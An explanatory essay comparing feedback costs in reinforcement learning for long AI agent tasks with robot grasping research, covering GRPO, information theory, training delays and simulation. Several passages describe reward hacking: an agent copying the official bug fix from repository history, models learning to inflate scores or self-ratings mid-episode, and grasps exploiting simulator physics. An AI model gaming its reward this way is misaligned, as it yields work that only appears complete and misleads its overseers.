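# Do long software and research tasks share the slow feedback of robotics?

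## Episodes, rewards and the cost of feedback

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed RL on games and robots long before they applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, date the current wave of RL training to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

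Robots learned slowly, partly because each attempt took time, cost money and was hard to score. Mathematics problems have none of these drawbacks, since a program can check a thousand answers in a moment by comparing them with the correct ones. But developers now want models to do much longer work, such as software projects that last several days, machine learning experiments that run for hours, and choosing research directions whose merits may stay unclear for months.

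Do long software and research tasks have the slow and costly feedback of robotics, or can simulation, division into smaller tasks and grading by other models avoid this? The answer affects estimates of takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capabilities would grow once AI systems did much of AI research. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, makes the comparison with robotics and is somewhat pessimistic about training on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days.

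### One step of training

An episode, or rollout, is a model's complete attempt at one task. It takes place in an environment, which consists of the files, tools, simulated websites or physical workspace that the model can act on. At the end, a grader assigns a score, called the reward. The grader may be a test suite, a measurement, a person or another model. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools.

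Suppose a function in a code repository miscounts the days in leap years, causing a test to fail, and an agent has to fix the bug. The agent receives a copy of the repository in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that engineers can reset. It reads and edits files, runs the program and eventually stops. A grader then runs the test and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

One attempt says little by itself, so the training system collects several. The model picks its words partly at random, and eight attempts at the leap-year bug will therefore differ. Say that two pass and six fail. The most common open-source algorithm, according to Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of its group. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula for the result, known as the advantage:

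advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text of the two passing attempts more likely and that of the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The updated model starts on the next batch of tasks. Chen and his co-authors give 8 or 16 as the usual group size, and 64 as an example for the harder job of writing low-level code for graphics chips.

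If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0, every reward equals the average, and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight pass, because every reward and the average are then 1. In both cases the group uses computing power but contributes nothing to the update, because no attempt scored higher than another.

Groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes a training run with 16 attempts per question, where every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups early on and in about 35% at the end. Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem in a run on coding tasks. On average, 55% of the problems were so easy for the model that every attempt passed.

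The signal is lost because each attempt is scored against its own group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses a fixed reference instead, so a pass always counts +1 and a failure always −1. A group of eight failures then pushes the model away from what it just did. On average, this makes a later group more likely to contain a success, if the model had some chance of success to begin with. This is weaker guidance than a working fix to imitate, and developers still try to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Hard tasks call for large groups because, at a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 has no successes about 72% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27% of the time.

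Even a mixed group gives coarse information. One failing attempt at the leap-year bug may have found the right function and corrected it, then broken something else with its last edit. GRPO applies the same −0.58 to every step. Working out which steps caused an episode's success or failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, cites a setup in which agents fixing bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a wrong action at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Averaging over many groups helps, since good steps turn up more often in successful attempts, but that takes more episodes.

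The reward can also be misleading. If the sandbox contains the repository's later history, the agent can look up the official fix and copy it. The test passes and the advantage is +1.73, just as for a genuine repair, so training makes copying more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended work. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to it was the most important quality of a training task.

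### What makes feedback cheap or expensive

Five properties determine how much a developer can learn from attempts at a task, and at what cost.

The cost of an episode includes generating the model's text, running the environment, and grading the result. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of the text alone for long coding tasks, which their company builds. They assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt, a length they expected within a year, at a retail price of $15 per million. One attempt then costs $7.50, and a group of 64 costs $480. Using the same task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. They used the retail price because the same chips could otherwise serve paying customers. For a robot, an episode also includes the cost of hiring the machine and often of paying somebody to watch it.

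An episode's wall-clock time is how long it takes on an ordinary clock. For software, this depends heavily on what the agent's code has to do. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary unit tests, which finish in seconds, with machine learning engineering, where running the agent's code once takes nearly 200 seconds on average because the code trains a model. The total machine time for a task is roughly the number of attempts times the steps in each attempt times the time per step. With eight attempts of 20 steps each, 200-second steps take almost nine hours in total, while three-second steps take eight minutes. Running the eight attempts in parallel cuts the wall-clock time for the 200-second steps to a little over an hour, but it can't easily be cut further because each step in an attempt depends on the result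 of the one before.

Standard RL treats every action as taking the same amount of time, so listing the files in a folder counts the same as an hour of model training (Tian and Yang, 2026). *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* addresses this by subtracting from each reward a penalty for the time the action took.

Tasks also differ in how long the score takes to arrive after the agent finishes. A test suite may take seconds. A model that reads and judges an essay takes longer, and a research proposal that took an afternoon to write may have no score until somebody has done the research. Grouping adds to the delay because a group is complete only when its slowest attempt is. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, a single straggler on one step took 7,500 seconds, more than two hours.

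Training systems often keep updating the model during such waits. This saves time, but a late score then reflects the behaviour of older weights, and learning suffers if those weights are too many updates behind the current ones. Chen and colleagues capped the gap at 16 updates in two of their runs.

A score's reliability is separate from its speed. Graders are rarely perfect, as Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They can reward bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative), and reward hacking exploits false positives. A task is verifiable if a program can check automatically and reliably whether it succeeded. The leap-year bug comes close to that, as long as the sandbox hides the official fix and the test covers enough dates. Even then, the test can't distinguish a clean repair from a clumsy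 one that passes.

Finally, software tasks are easier to copy, reset and run in parallel than robot tasks. Engineers can save a repository exactly as it stands, run a hundred copies at once and delete them afterwards. A robot's workspace has to be physically returned to its starting position, and a hundred simultaneous attempts need a hundred robots.

Copying also helps with credit assignment. Engineers can restore the exact situation before turn 3, let the agent try a different action, and compare the later rewards to measure what the original action contributed. Zhang stresses that engineers must restore the environment too. Replaying the conversation to the model does not bring back changed files or a running database, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether an action helped or hurt.

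Running many attempts in parallel has limits even in software. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the roughly 1,000 runs of one evaluation should in theory take about a day. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people check suspicious runs for reward hacking. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 episodes at once, they exceeded the limits of their account with a sandbox provider, and some sandboxes then took an hour to start. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pesut and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of hosting coding attempts, because a small saving on each attempt adds up over the large numbers that training needs. However, these are engineering problems that money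 and better software can reduce.

### Three clocks

"A twelve-hour task" can mean three things. Human time is how long a skilled person would need. Agent time is how long the model takes to produce text and choose actions. Waiting time is how long the agent waits for something outside it to finish, such as a test, a training run or the movement of a motor. If the agent does nothing else while it waits, agent time and waiting time add up to the wall-clock time of the episode.

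The best-known measure of AI progress is confusing because it uses human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A time horizon of 20 hours wouldn't mean that the model works for 20 hours. METR describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, and says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

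Suppose an engineer would need twelve hours to rewrite a small program in another programming language, and an agent does it in about one hour. The agent spends about 42 minutes writing 150,000 tokens, at 60 tokens a second, and 18 minutes waiting for 60 runs of the test suite, at 18 seconds a run.

Real cases show gaps of this size and larger. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the result passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week makes the agent about 6 to 49 times faster. This ratio is rough because the human time is an estimate and the model may have seen the original program during training.

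Waiting time doesn't shrink in the same way. If each of the 60 test runs in the invented example were instead a 200-second run of machine learning code, the agent would wait 3 hours and 20 minutes. If each were an hour-long training run, the episode would last more than two and a half days. The agent time would still be 42 minutes, so a model that wrote ten times faster would save only 38 minutes.

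Human time also needs to be counted carefully, since a person who starts a training run can do something else until it ends. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study in which people used AI models to speed up a training script, set a limit of eight hours of "active human time", which separates work from waiting.

Agent time can also be long. A model worked for 19 days on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, in a single run that cost $2,600. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that runs on many other software tests last minutes or at most hours. Faster chips and models shorten an episode that is long because the agent has a lot to write. If the episode is long because the agent is waiting for a training run or a motor, shortening it requires a substitute, such as a smaller experiment or a simulator.

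## The argument that longer tasks make learning slower

The case that longer tasks slow learning has three parts. A pass or fail at the end of a long episode provides little information relative to the computing power the episode used. Each update to the model has to wait until episodes finish. The longer an episode is, the harder it is to trace the result to any particular step.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

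Information theory measures the information in a result by how much uncertainty it removes. The toss of a fair coin carries one bit, and a result that everyone expected carries almost nothing. If a model passes a task with probability p, its pass/fail score carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail score provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the probability of success, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.01, the average is about 0.08 bits. A success on such a hard task provides 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts on average, and each failure provides about 0.014 bits.

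Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, used this formula to contrast RL with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is". In pre-training, it receives the right answer, "blue", and the update makes "blue" more likely. With RL, it would have to guess a word, learn that it was wrong, and guess again, perhaps 100,000 times.

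Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, quantified the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model chooses from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying the right one takes about 16 bits at first. Most text soon becomes fairly predictable to the model, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and learned from about 10^13 tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens also gives 3 bits per token.

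RL yields far less information per token. An episode of 10,000 tokens, Ord's rough figure for early reasoning models, gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For longer work, he considers OpenAI's o3, which completed about half of the tasks that took people an hour and a half, and guesses that each attempt used about a million output tokens. The score then gives at most a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than pre-training, and only 0.08 millionths at a pass rate of 1%.

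Longer tasks can also lower the pass rate. Suppose an agent spends 2,000 tokens on each step and makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps. It passes 37% of tasks with 100 steps, and the score provides 0.95 bits of information for 200,000 tokens. It passes only 0.7% of tasks with 500 steps, and the score provides 0.06 bits for a million tokens. Making the task five times as long therefore cuts the information per token by a factor of about 80. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, and developers can pick tasks with a suitable pass rate. If the pass rate stays constant, the information per token falls only in proportion to the task's length.

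Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on training models to run projects that last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." This is true of a single copy of the model, but a thousand copies working in parallel would yield up to a thousand bits a month, if developers can copy the project and afford the computing power. An agent may also finish a month of human work in much less than a month, as Claude Opus 4.7 probably did when it rebuilt the bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours.

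### What the few bits are worth

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than they suggest in either kind of training. He also notes that graders can give partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Finally, he points out that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an agent succeeded nearly always matters for its task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters.

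*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this last point into a reply. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates. Ten updates can be enough for strong gains, whereas ten updates of pre-training would achieve almost nothing. According to the essay, this is because pre-training uses its bits to predict every word, and most words have no bearing on whether a task succeeds, while an RL score concerns only success.

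One comparison supports this. Developers can train a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token, as in pre-training. If bits per token determined how fast a model learns, this method should easily beat RL, because it extracts information from every token of the same kind of text. According to the essay, it works less well than RL in practice. The essay contains no experiment that measures the gap, and its author calls the theory speculative.

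A few bits are enough only because RL makes a comparatively small adjustment to a model that has already learned language, programming and a good deal about how people solve problems from pre-training. Earlier RL agents started from nothing and needed enormous amounts of play to learn Atari games that a person picks up in minutes. For work that is rare in ordinary text, such as long sessions with software tools, developers now often add a stage between pre-training and RL, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the desired behaviour. This raises the pass rate enough for RL to begin and leaves less to be learned through RL.

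These points explain how RL can work, but they only partly answer the concern that longer tasks slow learning. A bit about success may be worth a million bits about wording, but that applies to short tasks too. At the same pass rate, an episode of a million tokens yields a hundredth as much information per token as an episode of 10,000. Length would stop mattering only if the longer task's lessons were about a hundred times as valuable, or if the model needed far fewer of them.

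Ord thinks that RL's low information limits how broadly a model learns. RL can produce great skill at one thing, as it did with the board game Go, but DeepMind found that training an agent on one Atari game usually impeded its learning of another. He therefore expects RL to produce fewer of the surprising abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sees an advantage in RL's low information, because an update that changes only what success requires is less likely to overwrite the model's other knowledge.

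Inefficient training can also be worth the money, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, as Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. This makes the computing for long episodes easier to afford, but it doesn't make them finish sooner.

The number of attempts a model needs isn't fixed either. Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it learns a lot from each attempt or example. Better algorithms and more capable starting models should both improve sample efficiency. AI companies have strong reasons to improve it, but they publish little about their progress. Patel suspects that they have made little and have mainly collected more and better data. He estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words' worth of tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A student may do a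 textbook problem once or twice, whereas RL may use hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task. Running that many attempts is much harder when each one takes a day instead of a minute.

### A thousand updates in a row

In the simplest form of RL, the training system waits for a batch of episodes to finish, updates the model, and starts the next batch with the new weights. At that pace, 1,000 successive updates take about three and a half days with five-minute episodes and 500 days with twelve-hour episodes.

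Running more episodes in parallel can shorten training only by reducing the number of updates, because each update still has to wait twelve hours for its episodes to finish. A developer who runs 10,000 episodes per update instead of 100 gets a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, so each update can be somewhat larger and fewer may be enough. But random error falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so running a hundred times as many reduces it only by a factor of ten.

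Asynchronous training, in which the system starts new episodes continuously and updates the model whenever a batch finishes, helps more. If twelve-hour episodes start at staggered times, a batch can finish every five minutes, and 1,000 updates take about four days including the initial wait. However, each score then comes from a version of the model that is 144 updates old. In the runs described earlier, Chen and colleagues allowed a gap of at most 16 updates. With that limit, the system can make about 16 updates every twelve hours, so 1,000 updates take about a month.

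The time required therefore depends heavily on the tolerance for old attempts. A limit of 32 updates would halve the month, and a limit of 4 would stretch it to four months. Atari agents could learn from stored games of almost any age, but language models are much more sensitive to how old the attempts are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers a possible explanation. Old attempts push the weights in a slightly wrong direction. This does little harm early in training, when a roughly correct push still improves the model. A heavily trained model is already close to a good solution, so most changes would make it worse.

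Training systems can correct for age by giving each token more or less weight, depending on how likely the current model is to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, removes the error in theory. In practice, some weights become extremely large or small, which makes the updates noisy, and capping the weights brings back part of the error.

In his Interconnects essay on the next stage of RL, Nathan Lambert says that learning from outdated attempts is one of two obstacles to training on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days. In his optimistic case, new algorithms overcome it and RL spreads across several data centres. RL is fairly well suited to this, because the machines that generate attempts and the machines that update the weights need to communicate less often than machines in pre-training do.

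The figure of 500 days also assumes that the model needs 1,000 updates. Even without asynchronous training, ten updates with twelve-hour episodes would take five days, and a hundred would take 50 days. A model that already does most of a long task correctly might need only a few dozen updates, while one that has to learn a new skill through RL could need thousands.

### Which step deserves the credit

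Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer, even when time is unlimited. Suppose N steps contribute equally and independently to a final score. Each step accounts for 1/N of the variation in the score, and the effects of the other steps act as noise. The number of episodes needed to measure one step's effect with a given accuracy is therefore roughly proportional to N. Each episode also contains N steps, so the total amount of text needed grows roughly with N squared, and a task ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much.

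Real tasks are usually less uniform. A few decisions, such as which function to change, may matter far more than the rest, and their effects can be detected sooner. Learning is slowest on long tasks with many small, equally important decisions.

Lambert's second obstacle is this scarcity of scores. He says training used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and the next kind would need 1 million to 100 million. In his optimistic case, RL algorithms learn from a single final score for all of that text. He has a precedent in mathematics and code, where simpler methods that scored only the final answer won out when developers scaled them up. Researchers had once considered process reward models, which grade individual steps of reasoning, the most promising route. Lambert isn't sure that simple methods will work at all on much longer tasks. He also warns that a model could learn unwanted ways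 of raising its score in the middle of a long episode, where people would struggle to detect them.

People don't depend on final scores in this way. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns a great deal from running a company, but very little of it from the fact that the company failed. A model might similarly assess its own work as it goes and learn from many small successes and failures. For this to help, its assessments have to stay accurate even though training rewards it for favorable ones. Otherwise it may learn to produce work that it rates highly but that isn't good.

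Developers can also avoid much of the problem if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Lambert thinks this happened with Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, generating millions of tokens per query. OpenAI said that it trained the model on tasks that required a browser and Python, using the same methods as for o1. Lambert infers that RL made the model more reliable at the individual tasks within a longer job, and that the long-running behaviour came from prompting and from letting the model run for longer.

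*Reasoning Cache* provides some experimental support. It trains a small model to continue its reasoning from summaries. The model had a budget of 16,000 tokens in training and 512,000 at test time. Under those conditions, the method raised the score on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, from 40% to 70%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason for longer than it did in training, but weaker evidence about week-long projects, in which an agent has to keep track of changing files and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

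Other evidence suggests that carry-over has limits. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) attributes recent gains in autonomous work to Anthropic's training specifically on autonomous tasks. The hope had been that such abilities would follow from training on reasoning problems with almost no extra work, and on this account they did not. Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts and used with long ones may perform worse, though Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about how much text a model has to take in, and a project can last for days without filling a long context.

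The kind of task a model practices on is also a separate question from the task's length. A model may need to practice fixing software to become good at it, yet get most of that practice on tasks that take ten minutes. If so, 80,000 Hours could be right about reasoning problems, and short agentic tasks could still prepare models for much longer ones.

### Why progress has not slowed

By 2026, training tasks had grown longer, but progress was still fast. Patel asked why in the Dwarkesh Podcast's essay competition, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. He recalled two reasons to expect a slowdown. First, if a model has to work for days before anyone can score the result, each unit of computing power yields less reward signal. Second, companies had already increased RL computing by many factors of ten between GPT-4, o1 and o3, and they could not immediately do so again.

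Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, offers three explanations. One is that companies may have learned to use their computing power far more efficiently. He thinks the efficiency of complicated software depends less on brilliant ideas than on avoiding silly mistakes, and repeats a story about an early GPT-4 training run in which the code added up many small numbers in a low-precision format, which gives wrong results once the total becomes large. Fixing a few errors of that size could make up for much longer episodes. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and Goedecke doubts that even the companies know how much of their computing power does useful work.

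He also suggests that people can't judge the speed of progress well once models approach their own level of intelligence, so a slowdown might have gone unnoticed. This is the least convincing of his explanations, because tests of completed work don't rely on anyone's impression of how clever a model is.

Goedecke's remaining explanation concerns traits other than intelligence, such as familiarity with tools and persistence. He cites *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. In his reading of the outputs, models failed on large stacks because they recognized that the solution would take many hundreds of moves and did not attempt it. They could easily have written a program to solve the puzzle. He suspects that training on increasingly long tasks made later models less likely to give up.

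Persistence fits the reply to Ord particularly well, because a few bits of information might be enough to strengthen the habit of carrying on after a setback, and that habit helps with almost every long task. Early training on long tasks may have been unusually productive because it corrected such simple habits. Later gains could take more training if they depend on harder skills, such as recognising in the first hour that a software design will cause trouble on the third day.

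Another answer is that RL was never the main source of progress. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* gives more credit to pre-training, along with better data, prompting and products such as Claude Code. It argues that pre-training limits what a model can do and RL helps the model reach that limit. Patel also emphasizes data, describing companies that pay hundreds of experts per skill for worked examples, explanations and grading criteria. These materials give a model some chance of success before RL starts, so it has less to discover through long, expensive episodes.

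RL's early growth also required little extra computing because RL started as a small share of the total. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of computing and RL uses 1. Multiplying RL by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200. A third raises it to 1,100, adding 4.5 times the previous total.

For this reason, some forecasters expect growth to slow once RL takes a large share of computing. Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL computing to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computing when it answers. Companies could afford such increases only because they started with very little RL computing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*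 (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

One such forecast put the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons again doubling about every seven months. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. It may still come, but it would not by itself confirm the argument about long tasks, because RL would reach the same budget limit even if every episode lasted five minutes. Longer episodes would make RL reach that limit sooner, since ten times as much computing provides no additional episodes if each one requires ten times as much.

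Patel has since put more weight on whether developers can repeat a task than on how long it takes. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. His example is computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications. A program can easily check whether the model ordered the right item, yet Patel judged in June 2026 that progress had been much slower than in coding. One reason, he thinks, is that a shop such as Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build replicas of websites, and better coding models should make this cheaper, but they can't build a faithful replica of an election, a court case or a new company. An attempt at one of these may take months or years, and nobody can return to the start and change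 a single decision to see its effect.

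## Teaching a robot arm to grasp

Picking an object out of a bin usually takes a robot arm less than a minute. Robots learned this skill slowly because they needed hundreds of thousands of attempts, and each attempt occupied a real arm. Two Google projects, from 2016 and 2018, show where the time went.

### Hundreds of thousands of attempts

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. Each arm had a two-finger gripper, an over-the-shoulder camera, and a metal bin of household and office objects in front of it. The arms began by moving at random and picked something up on 10 to 30% of those attempts.

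The researchers used the results to train a neural network to predict the probability of a successful grasp from a camera image and a proposed gripper movement. The software chose each movement in three rounds. In each round, it rated 64 candidates with the network and kept the best six, then drew 64 similar candidates for the next round. It chose a new movement two to five times a second, so the arm could follow an object that rolled away.

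The finished system succeeded on 80 of 100 attempts to grasp objects it had never handled, compared with 65 for a hand-designed system. It needed most of the data to reach that success rate. When emptying a bin, it failed on 47.5% of attempts after training on the first eighth of the data, 25% after half and 17.5% after all of it. The researchers updated the network only four times in the two months.

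In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) gave the arm more freedom by letting it open and close its gripper at any time and decide when an attempt was over. Random movements almost never succeed under those conditions, so the researchers started with a simple script that succeeded on 15 to 30% of attempts, and switched to the learned controller once its success rate reached 50%. Seven arms made 580,000 attempts over four months.

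Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of taking a given action in a given situation. For each step before the last, it moves the estimate towards

value of an action = reward for the step + 0.9 × value of the best action at the next step.

A successful grasp earns a reward of 1 at the end, and every earlier step earns a reward of −0.05. If the last step has a value of 1, the step before it has a target of −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85, and the step before that has a target of 0.715. The final reward thus affects the targets of earlier steps, and each action gets its own estimate, whereas GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage.

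This calculation works whichever version of the network chose the action, so attempts from months earlier stay useful. Training on the 580,000 stored attempts alone gave a success rate of 87% on unfamiliar objects. Another 28,000 attempts with up-to-date versions of the controller raised it to 96%. The 2016 method, trained on about 900,000 attempts, reached 78% on the same test. Q-learning also reached 78% with 320,000 attempts, so a better algorithm cut the number of grasps needed by almost two thirds.

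### How fast an arm can practise

The papers' figures give a rough rate of practice. Levine and colleagues don't state how many hours a day their arms ran, so the table assumes they ran around the clock for 60 days. If they ran for less time, their rate while running was higher. A still earlier study, by Pinto and Gupta, reports its hours directly.

| Project | Attempts | Assumption | Arm-hours | Attempts per arm per hour |
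|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | 50,000 | 700 robot hours, as stated | 700 | 71 |
| Levine and colleagues | 800,000 | 14 arms, day and night | 20,160 | 40 |
| Levine and colleagues | 800,000 | 6 arms, day and night | 8,640 | 93 |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 580,000 | 800 robot hours, as stated | 800 | 725 |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 580,000 | 800 hours on each of 7 arms | 5,600 | 104 |

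The rate of 725 an hour is hard to believe, because it allows only five seconds for an attempt in which the arm makes up to 20 movements, lifts the object, drops it and photographs the bin. The paper's "800 robot hours" probably means 800 hours during which all seven arms were running. If so, each arm made an attempt about every 35 seconds, which is much closer to the rates in the other projects, and the arms were collecting data for only about a quarter of the four months.

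A single arm making 104 attempts an hour would need almost eight months, running nonstop, to make 580,000 attempts. Seven arms working at the same rate would need about 38 hours to make the final 28,000.

### Why practice was slow

Faster computers can choose a movement sooner, but the motors still have to move the arm and the object still has to fall back into the bin. Beyond a certain computing speed, getting more attempts per hour requires buying more arms.

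Arms also wear out and break down. The grippers in the 2016 project wore unevenly, until their fingers had visibly different shapes, though the network learned to cope with varied hardware as a result. In the 2018 project, faults sometimes stopped the arms, and data collection could stall for hours if nobody was there to restart them. The researchers had to tie the pace of training to the arrival of new attempts, so that during a breakdown the network didn't train too long on the few attempts it already had.

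Kalashnikov and colleagues set hard limits on each arm's movements to prevent damage from collisions. Small round objects sometimes rolled into corners beyond those limits, where no controller could have picked them up.

Grasping needs less human help between attempts than most physical tasks, because the arm creates a new starting position each time it drops an object back into the bin. In the 2018 project, people swapped the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms alone at night and on weekends. But in one test, the arm had to break up a toy block puzzle before it could grasp a piece, and the researchers put the puzzle back together after each of the 24 grasps. Even with a bin, nobody can put ten objects back in exactly the same positions.

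Grasping is also easy to score. In 2016, the system first checked whether the fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart, which would mean something was between them. This test missed thin objects, so the researchers added another. The camera photographed the bin before and after the arm dropped whatever it was holding. If the photographs differed, the arm had picked something up.

The 2018 project relied on the photographs alone. In its final test, the system scored 28 of 714 grasps as failures. The researchers checked those 28 and found that three had succeeded. A grader this accurate is good enough for training, and it gives its score within seconds. But a pair of photographs can't as easily show whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly or tightened a screw properly. Those tasks need extra sensors, a person, or a model that can judge video.

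Grasping therefore had short episodes, quick scores and a reliable grader. Learning was still slow because it took many attempts, and developers couldn't copy the arms or make them much faster.

The skill was also narrow. Levine and colleagues expected their network to do poorly on robots that differed much from theirs, and on shelves, because it had practiced only on flat surfaces. A developer who wanted it to work in either case would have had to collect much of the data again.

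### Practice in simulation

A simulator replaces the arm and the bin with a program that calculates how they would move. It can run faster than real time, run in many copies at once, and restart from exactly the same position. It also records where every object is, so scoring a grasp needs no camera. Kalashnikov and colleagues ran up to 1,000 simulated arms at once and could finish a large experiment within a few hours.

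However, they used simulation only to try out ideas, and trained every controller for the real arms only on real attempts. Learning on real arms took much more data and time than in simulation, which they attributed to real physics, the greater visual variety of real scenes, and properties of the robot that the simulator left out.

Simulated results could also be a poor guide to an idea's value. One change to the algorithm made only a small difference in simulation but raised success on real arms from 63% to 81%. The simulator's physics may not be the cause, because the simulated test used fresh attempts and the real one used stored attempts. Small training runs can mislead AI researchers about large ones in a similar way.

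A controller that works in simulation often does worse on a real robot, a loss researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Contact between objects is a major cause. Forces change abruptly when a finger touches a surface, and an error of a millimetre can make the finger push an object away instead of gripping it. Friction is hard to predict because it depends on the material, dust, and how worn the gripper is.

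Soft objects are harder still. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but describing a crumpled plastic bag may take thousands. Many of the failures in the 2018 test involved a soft toy octopus, which the arm would lift by a tentacle and then drop. To predict such a slip, a simulator would have to model how the tentacle stretches and how its surface grips the finger.

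RL can make these errors worse through a form of reward hacking. If a simulated object sticks to the finger slightly too well, training favours grasps that depend on the extra grip, and those grasps fail on the real arm.

One remedy is to vary the simulation so widely that the real world falls within the range the controller has practised. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used this approach at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* to train a five-fingered hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. A standard algorithm worked out which turns to make, and the neural network controlling the hand had to make them without dropping the cube.

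Training began with one set of values for physical properties such as cube size and finger friction. Whenever the controller did well at the edge of a property's current range, the system widened that range. The network had a memory, so it could use the first moments of an attempt to adjust to the physics. Such a network can also adjust to a real hand whose exact friction nobody has measured.

The project used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, collected over several months. By comparison, the 800,000 grasps of 2016 took between one and about two and a half years of arm time. Simulation made far more practice possible, but the resulting skill was still unreliable on the real hand. The best controller solved the cube in 20% of trials from the hardest starting positions and in 60% from easier ones.

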